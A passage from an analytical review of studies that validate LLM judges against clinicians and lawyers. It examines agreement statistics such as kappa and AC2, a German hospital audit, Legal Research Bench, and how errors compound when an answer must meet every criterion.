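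The judge and the assistant were both Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they may share gaps in knowledge, although the judge also had its own store of clinical guidance. Physicians labelled the responses, so the 35 wrong responses that the judge passed would include any with an error that the physicians noticed and both models missed. The study can't show whether a judge built on an unrelated model would have passed fewer.

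Collaco and colleagues examined the 50 good answers that the judge had rejected. The judge had rejected half of them as incomplete or not specific enough. They did not do the same analysis for the 35 wrong responses that the judge passed, although these are the ones that could hurt a patient. Missed errors also count equally, so a vague reply about when to shower would count as much as a wrong instruction about blood thinners.

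### Accuracy and completeness

A judge that recognises wrong statements may still be poor at noticing omissions. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, the study of eye-care answers, two doctors and a panel of LLMs rated the same 640 answers. The table shows kappa for each pair of raters.

| Quality | Judge and ophthalmologist | Judge and resident | The two doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
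| Accuracy | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Empathy | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Completeness | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

The judge agreed with each doctor more than the doctors agreed with each other on accuracy and empathy, but less on completeness. Agreement on accuracy was high partly because the judge used reference answers written by the ophthalmologist, which already reflected that doctor's view of each question.

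The researchers also chose the 640 answers so that the judge had marked about half of them inaccurate. The judge marked only 296 of the study's 6,400 answers inaccurate, so the sample must contain nearly all of those but only about one in 18 of the answers it passed. The judge and the ophthalmologist disagreed on about 67 answers. If 20 of these were wrong answers that the judge had passed, they would represent about 350 wrong answers in the whole study. The judge would then have caught 93 percent of the errors in the sample but only about 41 percent overall. The kappa of 0.79 can't rule this out, so it gives only weak support to the study's finding that the best models were more than 98 percent accurate.

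According to Collaco and colleagues, Williams and colleagues (2026) also found large differences between criteria when comparing how several LLM judges and clinicians rated answers to real questions from community health workers. The best judge was equivalent to the clinicians on only four of 11 criteria, and performance varied by language.

A careful validation can also leave a judge untested on the cases it later scores. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) had LLMs write second opinions on 300 difficult published cases. Physicians rated opinions on 110 cases, and the researchers used the ratings to calibrate a judge, which then scored 3,040 reports on the other 190. Those 190 cases were held out to test the models, but physicians did not rate the reports on them, so they can't test the judge.

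### The German hospital audit

In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) asked what would change if a judge replaced the experts. They used four sets of German texts from University Hospital Essen, which clinicians had already rated independently. The last column gives the experts' agreement as Gwet's AC1 or as AC2, the version of AC1 that gives partial credit for near misses.

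| Texts | Judge's task | Items | Experts per item | Experts' agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports | Score seven criteria from 1 to 5 | 105 | 3 or 4 | 0.96 |
| Summaries of nursing notes | Score eight criteria from 1 to 5 and answer two yes-or-no questions | 97 | 4 or more | 0.80 for scores |
| Discharge summaries, one by a clinician and one by an LLM | Choose the better one on five criteria | 35 pairs | 4 | 0.78 |
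| Letters explaining cancer findings to patients | Say whether a section contains a serious error | 710 sections | 2 | 0.89 |

The six judges were open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own computers without sending patient data elsewhere. The researchers tested each judge with the experts' rubric alone, with added rules from the experts' training materials, and with worked examples. They also tested a panel of three judges that decided by majority vote.

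No judge did well at everything. On the report summaries, every judge's scores differed from the experts' median by more than the human benchmark of 0.53 points. On the nursing summaries, most judges' scores differed from the median by about the human benchmark of 0.82 points. In the patient letters, judges caught between 13 and 90 percent of serious errors, depending on the judge. No judge matched the experts' accuracy in choosing between discharge summaries.

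Prompts that included the rules used to train the human raters made every judge's scores less accurate. Worked examples brought several judges' scores closer to the experts' and helped all six judges choose between summaries. But the examples raised the share of errors that one judge caught by 17 percentage points and lowered another's by 15. No prompt improved any judge on all three kinds of task, so a prompt that works for scoring needs a separate test before anyone uses it to find errors. The panel of three judges was no better than a single judge.

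### Replacing the experts

Pakull and colleagues then carried out a decision-impact analysis, which compares the decisions that follow from the experts' labels with those that follow from the judge's, item by item. For each kind of task, they used a judge that had agreed well with the experts.

| Decision | Judge | Share that changed or that the judge missed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score category | gpt-oss-120b with examples | 57.2% changed | 48.5% to 64.8% |
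| Winner of a pair | gpt-oss-120b with examples | 41.7% changed | 26.9% to 58.4% |
| Serious error in a letter | Qwen3-235B with rules | 10% missed | 5% to 18% |

Most of the changed scores moved in a consistent direction. On the report summaries, gpt-oss-120b scored conciseness 1.31 points too high on average and accuracy 0.66 points too high, but thoroughness 0.48 points too low. A hospital that relied on these scores would think its summaries were more concise and accurate, but less thorough, than its clinicians did, and might ask for longer ones.

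The bias could also depend on the text. The judge rated usefulness too high on the report summaries and too low on the nursing summaries, so a correction learned on one set would have made the scores on the other less accurate.

For the discharge summaries, the experts chose the human-written text in 84.6 percent of decisions, the LLM's in 7.4 percent, and neither in 8.0 percent. The judge chose the human-written text in 66.3 percent and the LLM's in 33.7 percent, and never declared a tie. When the order of the two texts was reversed, all six judges changed their verdicts towards the LLM's text more often than towards the clinician's. Qwen3-235B wrote the LLM summaries, but other judges favoured them more strongly than it did. This points to a general preference for machine-written text, as in the study of replies to patients' messages.

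### Why the agreement statistics looked good

Even with these changes, agreement was at a level many papers would call substantial or almost perfect. Pooled over all criteria, the judges' AC2 was between 0.62 and 0.87 on the report summaries and between 0.69 and 0.86 on the nursing summaries. Agreement was this high despite the changes mainly because of the statistic used to measure it.

Suppose the experts give every summary a 4 and the judge gives every summary a 5. The judge is wrong every time. With quadratic weights on a five-point scale, an error of one point counts as only 1/16 of the largest possible error, so the weighted agreement is 15/16, or 0.94. AC2 puts the agreement expected by chance at 0.47 here, which gives

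AC2 = (0.94 − 0.47) / (1 − 0.47) = 0.88.

A judge that never chose the right category would therefore count as "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale, even though its weighted kappa would be 0. Something close to this happened with the nursing summaries. Every judge had an AC2 above 0.9 for how well organised the summaries were, yet gpt-oss-120b scored at least 48 percent of them too high.

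The search for serious errors has a different problem because most sections contain none. The interval around the 10 percent miss rate suggests that about 90 of the 710 sections contained a serious error. A judge that flagged nothing would then have an AC1 of about 0.86, slightly above the judges' median of 0.84. The judge that caught 90 percent of the errors had the lowest AC1, 0.517, because it raised many false alarms. Someone who chose the judge with the highest AC1 could have chosen one that missed most of the errors.

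The audit and the favourable study by Croxford and colleagues differ less than their conclusions suggest. Both used versions of the same rubric and calculated AC2, which was 0.826 for o3-mini, within the range of the German judges. Pakull and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion largely because they also counted the changed categories.

### How far to trust the audit's figures

The 57.2 percent figure needs a human comparison. On the report summaries, the human benchmark was 0.53 points from the panel's median, so replacing the panel with one clinician would also have changed many categories. The figure also counts a change from 4 to 5 the same as a change from 2 to 3, although only the second would affect a hospital that accepts every summary scoring at least 3. A decision-impact analysis is more useful if it counts only changes that would lead someone to act differently, and reports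 the same count for individual experts.

The 41.7 percent includes the experts' ties, which the judge could not match because it never declared a tie. Excluding them lowers the figure to about 37 percent. The experts were very good at recognising which summary a person had written, and their agreement on that question was 0.93. They may have favoured some human-written summaries because they recognised them, so part of the judges' apparent bias could be bias in the experts' ratings.

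The judge's 10 percent miss rate may be lower than a single oncologist's. A section counted as faulty if either oncologist had found a serious error in it. If their agreement of 0.89 refers to the same labels, each oncologist on average flagged about two thirds of the faulty sections. The judge caught about 90 percent, but it probably also flagged about a third of the sound sections. A clinician who read only the flagged sections would read about 280 of the 710 and find about 81 of the 90 errors. This could be useful for a first check, but the other nine errors would still reach patients if nobody read the rest.

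Pakull and colleagues also report that the judges differed most from the experts on items where the experts were unanimous, but this result depends on how they measured the difference. They compared the spread of the judge's scores with the spread of the experts' scores, so any departure from a unanimous score counts heavily. By average error in points, the judges did slightly better on those items than on the others.

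The results may also not apply elsewhere, because all the texts and experts came from one German hospital. The judges were open-weight models from 2025, some compressed to fit the hospital's hardware, so stronger models may do better. But the results are probably a little optimistic for the models tested, because the researchers chose the judges for the substitution test by their agreement with the same experts on the same items. Each kind of task used different texts, so it is hard to tell whether choosing between texts is harder for LLMs than the other tasks, or whether discharge summaries are harder than the other texts. The result for choosing between texts is also imprecise, because it is based on only 35 pairs of discharge summaries.

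### Where judges did well and where they did badly

Judges did best when they had clear labels to choose from and evidence to check against. The surgery judge had approved guidelines and four defined classes. Pakull and colleagues cite a similar result by Chung and colleagues (2026), whose system checked single statements against patients' records and agreed with clinicians 93.2 percent of the time. Clinicians agreed with each other at most 88.5 percent of the time. But a well-defined task isn't enough on its own, since one judge in the German audit caught only 13 percent of serious errors.

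The evidence is least favourable to LLM judges when they compare a clinician's text with a machine's. The German audit and the study of patients' messages both found that the judges favoured the machine's text more than clinicians did. A hospital shouldn't use an LLM judge alone to decide whether a chatbot writes better than its staff.

LLM judges repeatedly have trouble scoring completeness. The eye-care judge struggled with it, and gpt-oss-120b scored thoroughness too low in the German audit. Omissions are probably harder to judge than stated claims because the judge has to know what should have been there. Judges do better when the rubric names the missing item. In VERA-MH, the clinicians gave the worst rating for failing to ask about suicidal thoughts 53 percent of the time, and GPT-4o did so 50 percent of the time. A rubric that asks whether a summary mentions the patient's allergy is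 therefore likely to work better than one that asks whether the summary is complete.

A judge's results also depend on which experts it is compared with. The MedHELM panel's intraclass correlation with clinicians was only 0.47, yet this exceeded the clinicians' agreement with each other, while o3-mini reached 0.818 against the median of seven physicians. Much of that difference may reflect the references rather than the judges. In *ClinConsensus*, the same judges did worse against senior physicians than against a group made up mostly of residents. Of these studies, the surgery study has the most convincing reference for a judge's everyday use, because two physicians independently rated every real exchange before settling their differences.

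The table sets out the claims that each study supports and the main ones that it leaves open.

| Study | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | An LLM can match physicians about as well as they match each other | Whether its verdicts are correct where physicians disagree |
| MedHELM | A panel of LLMs can stand in for one clinician with similar consistency | Whether its scores are accurate |
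| Ren | Choosing a strict or lenient judge to suit the use | How the judges do on midwives' own questions |
| Croxford and colleagues | Ranking record summaries by quality | Whether one summary is good enough to use |
| Bentley and colleagues | Comparing chatbots on simulated suicide-risk conversations | Clearing a chatbot as safe, and conversations with real users |
| Collaco and colleagues | Monitoring this assistant and picking out responses for physicians to check | How dangerous the missed errors are, and other assistants |
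| *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* | Checking eye-care answers for accuracy against a reference answer | How many errors the judge misses among the answers it passes |
| Williams and colleagues | Using the best judge on the four criteria where it was equivalent to clinicians | The other seven criteria |
| Pakull and colleagues | Using the best error detector for a first check, with experts reading further | Stronger models, other hospitals and other languages |

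## What the legal validation studies established

In law, qualified people can reach opposite conclusions from the same facts, so an evaluator has to decide whose conclusion an LLM judge should match. *AppellateGen* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which LLMs draft appeal judgments, reports that Chinese appeal courts had a reversal rate of 10 to 11 percent between 2021 and 2023. Some reversals follow from new evidence, but others correct the lower court's reading of the law. In the Thai bar-exam study, three examiners also disagreed over a missing citation.

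A legal question can also have several right answers. Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, turned Korean court judgments into grading criteria. They found at least 25 Supreme Court decisions that support the same rule, although each judgment cites only one or two of them. An LLM judge that compared an answer's citations with those in a single judgment would mark many good answers wrong, so the researchers left citations out of the grading.

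The right answer also depends on the country. Chinese appeal courts can re-examine the facts and admit new evidence, while appeal courts in common-law countries usually accept the facts that the lower court found. A draft appeal judgment that reweighs the evidence may therefore be correct in China but wrong in a common-law country, so validating an LLM judge in one legal system is only weak evidence that its scores can be trusted in another.

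Finally, having lawyers check answers is expensive. Lee and colleagues paid seven licensed lawyers about $187 an hour, and checking 44 answers took them almost 13 hours in total. At that rate, grading every answer in Legal Research Bench by hand would cost about $150,000. Some studies use less senior graders, such as the law students in the study of human rights cases.

Benchmark designers often keep only questions that lawyers can agree on. Legal Research Bench includes a question only if its answer is objective enough for attorneys to agree on. Lee and colleagues removed cases about damages or shares of fault, where Korean courts have discretion. This selection makes validation feasible but leaves the judge untested on the questions where lawyers disagree most.

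### Attorneys and judges on Legal Research Bench

The evaluation company Vals AI built Legal Research Bench and published how it chose the benchmark's judge. Three attorneys and three candidate judges each marked the same 341 criteria as met or not met. The criteria came from 45 answers that models had given to 15 questions. The reference was the attorneys' majority verdict. By majority, they marked 231 criteria as met and 110 as unmet. The last two columns are calculated from the published error rates.

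| Candidate judge | Agreement with the majority | Kappa | Met criteria it accepts | Unmet criteria it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (chosen) | 87.4% | 0.715 | 90% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.4% | 0.726 | 86% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.5% | 0.708 | 85% | 90% |

GPT-5.4 marked 19 of the 110 unmet criteria as met, or about one in six. Drozdov and colleagues report these false positives as 5.6 percent, which is their share of all 341 criteria.

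The attorneys' own agreement was 83.4 percent, with a kappa of 0.644, and the paper concludes that all three judges exceed this human baseline. Whether they do depends on how the paper calculated the 83.4 percent, which is unclear. The text describes it as the attorneys' agreement with the majority label, but a note under the results describes it as agreement between pairs of attorneys.

If the text is right, each attorney's own vote counted toward the majority they were scored against. That favours the attorneys, so the judges' higher scores would be even more impressive. But the attorneys would have split on half of the criteria, and any two of them would have agreed only 67 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, even a flawless judge would match their majority on only about 89 percent of the criteria. It's unlikely that three different judges all came within about two points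 of that.

The note is more plausible. If it is right, the paper compares the judges with a majority of three attorneys but compares each attorney with one colleague at a time, which favours the judges. The attorneys would then have split on 85 criteria. If all errors were independent, a typical attorney would be right on about 91 percent of the criteria and GPT-5.4 on about 89 percent.

GPT-5.4 disagreed with the attorneys' majority on 43 criteria. The paper doesn't report how many of those the attorneys were unanimous on, which would settle the question without assuming independence. If they were unanimous on 21, GPT-5.4 agreed with individual attorneys exactly as often as they agreed with each other. If they were unanimous on more than 21, it agreed with them less often.

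On whole answers, GPT-5.4 falls slightly behind the attorneys' baseline even without any adjustment. It agreed with the majority on 86.7 percent of the 45 answers, compared with 87.9 percent for the baseline. All these differences are small for a sample in which many criteria come from the same answer. The results support the more modest claim that GPT-5.4 applies these rubrics about as consistently as one attorney would.

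That claim holds without the easy questions. When Drozdov and colleagues excluded four questions whose criteria had nearly uniform labels, GPT-5.4's kappa fell only to 0.705. But the attorneys who graded seem to have come from the group that wrote and reviewed the questions, so outside attorneys might agree less with them and with the judge.

The check for whether judges favor their own provider's models is less convincing. Each judge agreed least with the attorneys on answers from those models, which the paper cites as evidence that no judge graded them leniently. But agreement falls whether a judge scores too high or too low, so a judge that overrated its own provider's models would produce the same pattern. Any such bias would matter for the ranking, because GPT-5.4 graded GPT-5.5, which came second, only 2.9 points behind Claude Opus 4.8.

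### How errors compound when every criterion counts

The legal AI company Harvey also requires an answer to meet every criterion. As noted in the first section, wrong rejections can add up quickly under this rule. Wrong acceptances matter much less, because an answer that misses one of nine criteria passes only if the judge wrongly marks that criterion as met and also marks the other eight as met.

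Write *s* for the share of met criteria that the judge accepts and *c* for the share of unmet criteria that it rejects. If its errors are independent, an answer that misses *k* of its *m* criteria passes with probability

*s*^(*m* − *k*) × (1 − *c*)^*k*.

| Judge | Passes an answer that meets all nine criteria | Passes an answer that misses one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25% | 3% |
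| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23% | 3% |

If 40 of 100 answers met all nine of their criteria, 30 missed one and 30 missed three, GPT-5.4 would pass about 17 of the 100, Gemini 11 and Claude 10. Drozdov and colleagues were therefore right to prefer GPT-5.4 to Gemini, despite Gemini's slightly higher kappa. But balanced errors on single criteria don't produce a balanced result on whole answers, since even GPT-5.4 would pass far fewer than the 40 that met every criterion.

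A lenient judge would come closer to the true pass rate. If it accepted 97 percent of met criteria and rejected only 65 percent of unmet ones, it would agree with the attorneys on about 87 percent of individual criteria, as often as GPT-5.4 does. It would pass 40 of the 100 answers, the correct number, but about nine of those would be faulty. It would be suitable for estimating the pass rate on this mix of answers, but not for deciding whether an individual answer passes.

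GPT-5.4's errors seem to have changed fewer verdicts on whole answers than the formula predicts. It disagreed with the attorneys on only six of the 45 answers. If it passed about as many answers as they did, the reported kappa of 0.710 implies that roughly 16 of the 45 were fully correct. About 29 would also fit, but no model on the benchmark passes more than 43 percent. If its errors were independent, GPT-5.4 would have wrongly failed about nine of those 16. Its errors probably cluster in a few answers or fall on answers that would fail anyway, but with so few correct answers, the difference could also be due to luck.

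Compounding errors could also make questions with long rubrics look harder than they are. The models' pass rate falls from 41.8 percent on questions with six or fewer criteria to 15.2 percent on those with 13 or more. Questions with more criteria may be harder, but the judge's errors alone could produce much of this drop. If those errors are independent, GPT-5.4 as judge would pass 52 percent of fully correct answers to questions with six criteria and only 24 percent with 13.

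The answers in the calibration study were graded on 7.6 criteria on average, compared with 9.4 in the whole benchmark, where the longest rubric has 31. Drozdov and colleagues describe their published pass rates as slightly conservative. That may be true for short rubrics, but they haven't tested it separately on long ones. Such a test would require attorneys to grade a sample of answers to the questions with the most criteria.

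### What a weak consensus can validate

Legal Research Bench tests whether an answer makes specific points. Raina and colleagues had graders judge thoroughness, which is harder to define. The graders compared a model's reasoning with that of the European Court of Human Rights on the four steps the Court uses in free-expression cases: whether the state interfered with the right, whether the interference was lawful, whether it had a legitimate aim and whether it was necessary. They scored how thoroughly the model had worked through each step from 1 to 5, or 0 if the step was missing.

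In the study described in the first section, the three LLM judges agreed with each other (alpha 0.41) much more than the three law students did (0.09). The judges' correlations with the students' average were 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.33 for GPT-5.5. The paper concludes that LLM judges are "reliable but not a valid substitute for human evaluation".

The first half of that conclusion holds for thoroughness but not for conciseness, which the same graders also scored. The judges' alpha on conciseness was 0.08, slightly below the students' 0.11. On average, DeepSeek scored the answers 0.44 points higher than the students did, and Claude scored them 0.54 points lower.

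The second half depends on the students' average being a good reference. If 0.09 is the right measure of one student's reliability, the reliability of the average of three is

3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) = 0.23.

The first section gave a limit of about 0.5 for a flawless judge, which is the square root of this figure, or 0.48. Dividing the observed correlations by 0.48 estimates how well the judges would correlate with a perfectly reliable version of the same consensus. The estimates are 0.33 for Claude, 0.50 for DeepSeek and 0.69 for GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5 might be a reasonable judge and Claude a poor one.

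But these estimates are sensitive to the students' reliability. If its true value were 0.20, the estimate for GPT-5.5 would fall to 0.50. A consensus this weak can't show whether a judge's scores for single answers are valid.

An LLM judge that disagrees with human raters on individual answers can still support a comparison of averages, because random disagreements tend to cancel out over many ratings. Raina and colleagues tested three prompts for the model whose reasoning was being graded, and students gave 240 thoroughness ratings for each prompt. The students' average rose from 3.95 with a plain prompt to 4.45 with one written by a legal expert. The LLM judges gave lower average scores, 3.61 and 4.13, but the improvement was almost the same (0.52 points, compared with 0.50 for the students). All three students and all three LLM judges ranked the prompts in the same order.

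Someone choosing between these prompts could therefore have relied on the LLM judges. But comparing only three prompts is a small test, because ranking them at random would give the right order one time in six.

The judges also matched 96 to 98 percent of the students' verdicts on whether a step was present. This is weak evidence, because a judge that marked every step as present would have matched about 98 percent of them.

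A better test would include some poor analyses, such as ones that skip necessity or rely on a national ruling that a higher court had overturned. The scores would then spread out, and the evaluator could see whether the graders and the judges mark down the same faults. Practising human rights lawyers would also be a stronger reference than students, even students supervised by an expert.

### Smaller validations compared

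Several other legal studies also checked their LLM judges. *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs notice when a person seeking legal advice has left out an important fact. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) had LLMs play the parties and the mediator in civil disputes and rated how each mediation went. *Beyond Case Law*, described in the first section, tested answers to questions about statutes.

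| Study | Graders | Sample | Main result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Seven lawyers in two groups | 44 answers with 300 legal issues | Alpha of 0.87 between lawyers and 0.62 to 0.74 between lawyers and GPT or Gemini judges | Comparing models on cases where courts have no discretion |
| Yang and colleagues | Four legal experts | 50 appeal judgments | Kappa of 0.452 on reversals, rank correlations of 0.45 to 0.77 on quality | Roughly ranking drafts |
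| Zhang and colleagues | Two legal experts | 300 outputs from three tasks | 92.7% average agreement | Using the judge for narrow, well-defined checks |
| Chen and colleagues | Nine legal experts, three for each quality | 50 mediations for each quality | On satisfaction, kappa of 0.344 between experts and 0.358 between judge and majority | Comparing the risk of litigation, but not satisfaction |
| *Beyond Case Law* | Two of the authors | Answers to questions about statutes | 88.3% agreement on GPT-4o's answers | Checking answers against an official one, with a correction for strictness |

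The most consistent experts were the lawyers in Lee and colleagues' study. It probably helped that they had a detailed guide, which told them to check whether an answer raised each issue and reached the court's conclusion, including the exact sum and the date from which interest runs. One of the researchers works for the company whose database supplied the court judgments.

The scoring may also have raised the alpha. Half of the score depends on whether the answer predicts the court's final order, which is fairly easy to check. Agreement on the other legal issues could therefore be lower than 0.87.

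*Beyond Case Law* used its authors as graders, which is less of a problem because they worked from official answers. But authors know what their study is meant to find, so an outside lawyer should have graded some of the same answers.

### Claims that outrun their evidence

The best LLM judge reached an alpha of 0.74, well below the lawyers' 0.87, although Lee and colleagues say that their criteria make LLM evaluations comparable to those of licensed lawyers. The judge they examined most closely, Gemini 2.0 Flash, tended to accept legal concepts that were similar to the right one but not equivalent. The lawyers were stricter, even though their guide had told them to be generous about whether an answer raised an issue.

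They also argue that checking separate issues is more reliable than grading the whole answer from 0 to 10, because LLM judges agreed with each other more when they checked issues. No lawyers took part in that comparison, so it shows greater consistency but not greater accuracy. A benchmark based on the Greek bar exam provides better evidence. According to Raina and colleagues' description of it, LLM judges matched experts only when the judges had rubrics tied to passages that experts had marked.

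The kappa of 0.452 in *AppellateGen* is "moderate" on the usual Landis and Koch scale, but Yang and colleagues call it "substantial". The small sample of 50 cases is a bigger problem than the label. If half of the cases were reversals, the judge and the experts agreed on about 73 percent of the cases, and the 95 percent interval around kappa runs from about 0.20 to 0.70.

Yang and colleagues also describe the correlations with expert scores as strong or very strong for every quality, although the correlation for factual consistency is only 0.453. All the correlations have p-values below 0.001, but this shows only that they are unlikely to be zero. With 50 cases, a correlation of about 0.45 is enough to reach that level. The paper doesn't report how well the four experts agreed with each other on these cases, so the correlations can't be compared with the agreement between experts.

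The benchmark's labels are facts, laws and outcomes that DeepSeek-V3.2 extracted from the court documents, and the same model later served as the judge. Legal experts reviewed only the roughly 5 percent of cases in which the model had reported low confidence. The paper treats a kappa of 0.827 on those cases as proof that the whole process is reliable, but the review didn't cover mistakes the model made with confidence, which it might repeat when judging.

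In *LexPilot*, the average of 92.7 percent covers three different tasks. The judge had to decide whether a model had recognised that facts were missing, whether its question to the user was useful, and which outcome it had predicted. The last task mostly involves reading off a label. An average of 92.7 percent could come from 99, 97 and 82 percent, so it doesn't show that the judge is good at all three. Only the second task bears on the finding that even the best model fails to ask a useful question in about a quarter of consultations.

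The two experts in *LexPilot* had also helped write and correct the consultations. Each spent five hours on the 300 outputs, or one minute per output. That may be enough for a simple label, but it leaves little time to consider whether a question would bring out the fact that decides a case.

The mediation study by Chen and colleagues compares the judge with experts in the same flawed way as Legal Research Bench. It compares the experts with each other in pairs, but compares the judge with the majority view of three experts. The last column gives the range for three pairs of LLM judges.

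| Quality | Experts with each other | Judge with the majority | LLM judges with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction of the parties | 0.344 | 0.358 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| Consensus between the parties | 0.529 | 0.519 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Risk of litigation | 0.613 | 0.672 | 0.68 to 0.77 |

On consensus, the judge falls slightly short of the experts even with this advantage. The LLM judges agree with each other almost perfectly, and Chen and colleagues count this as further support for using them, although LLM judges can share the same mistakes. The judge does better on litigation risk, but nobody can check whether a simulated dispute would have ended in court.

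Satisfaction is the least certain of the three. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it is subjective, but still use it to support a conclusion about human behaviour. When all the simulated parties tended to give way, 97 percent of mediations succeeded, but the satisfaction score was only 53 out of 100, compared with 59 when they all sought a compromise. Chen and colleagues interpret this as surface-level consensus, in which people agree outwardly but remain dissatisfied.

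A difference of about five points could easily come from the judge. The same model played the parties and rated their satisfaction, and its ratings may only reflect an assumption that people who give way are unhappy. The study includes more than 14,000 simulated mediations, which makes the averages precise but doesn't make the satisfaction scores more valid. Real parties who rated their own mediations would be a better reference for satisfaction than any panel of legal experts.
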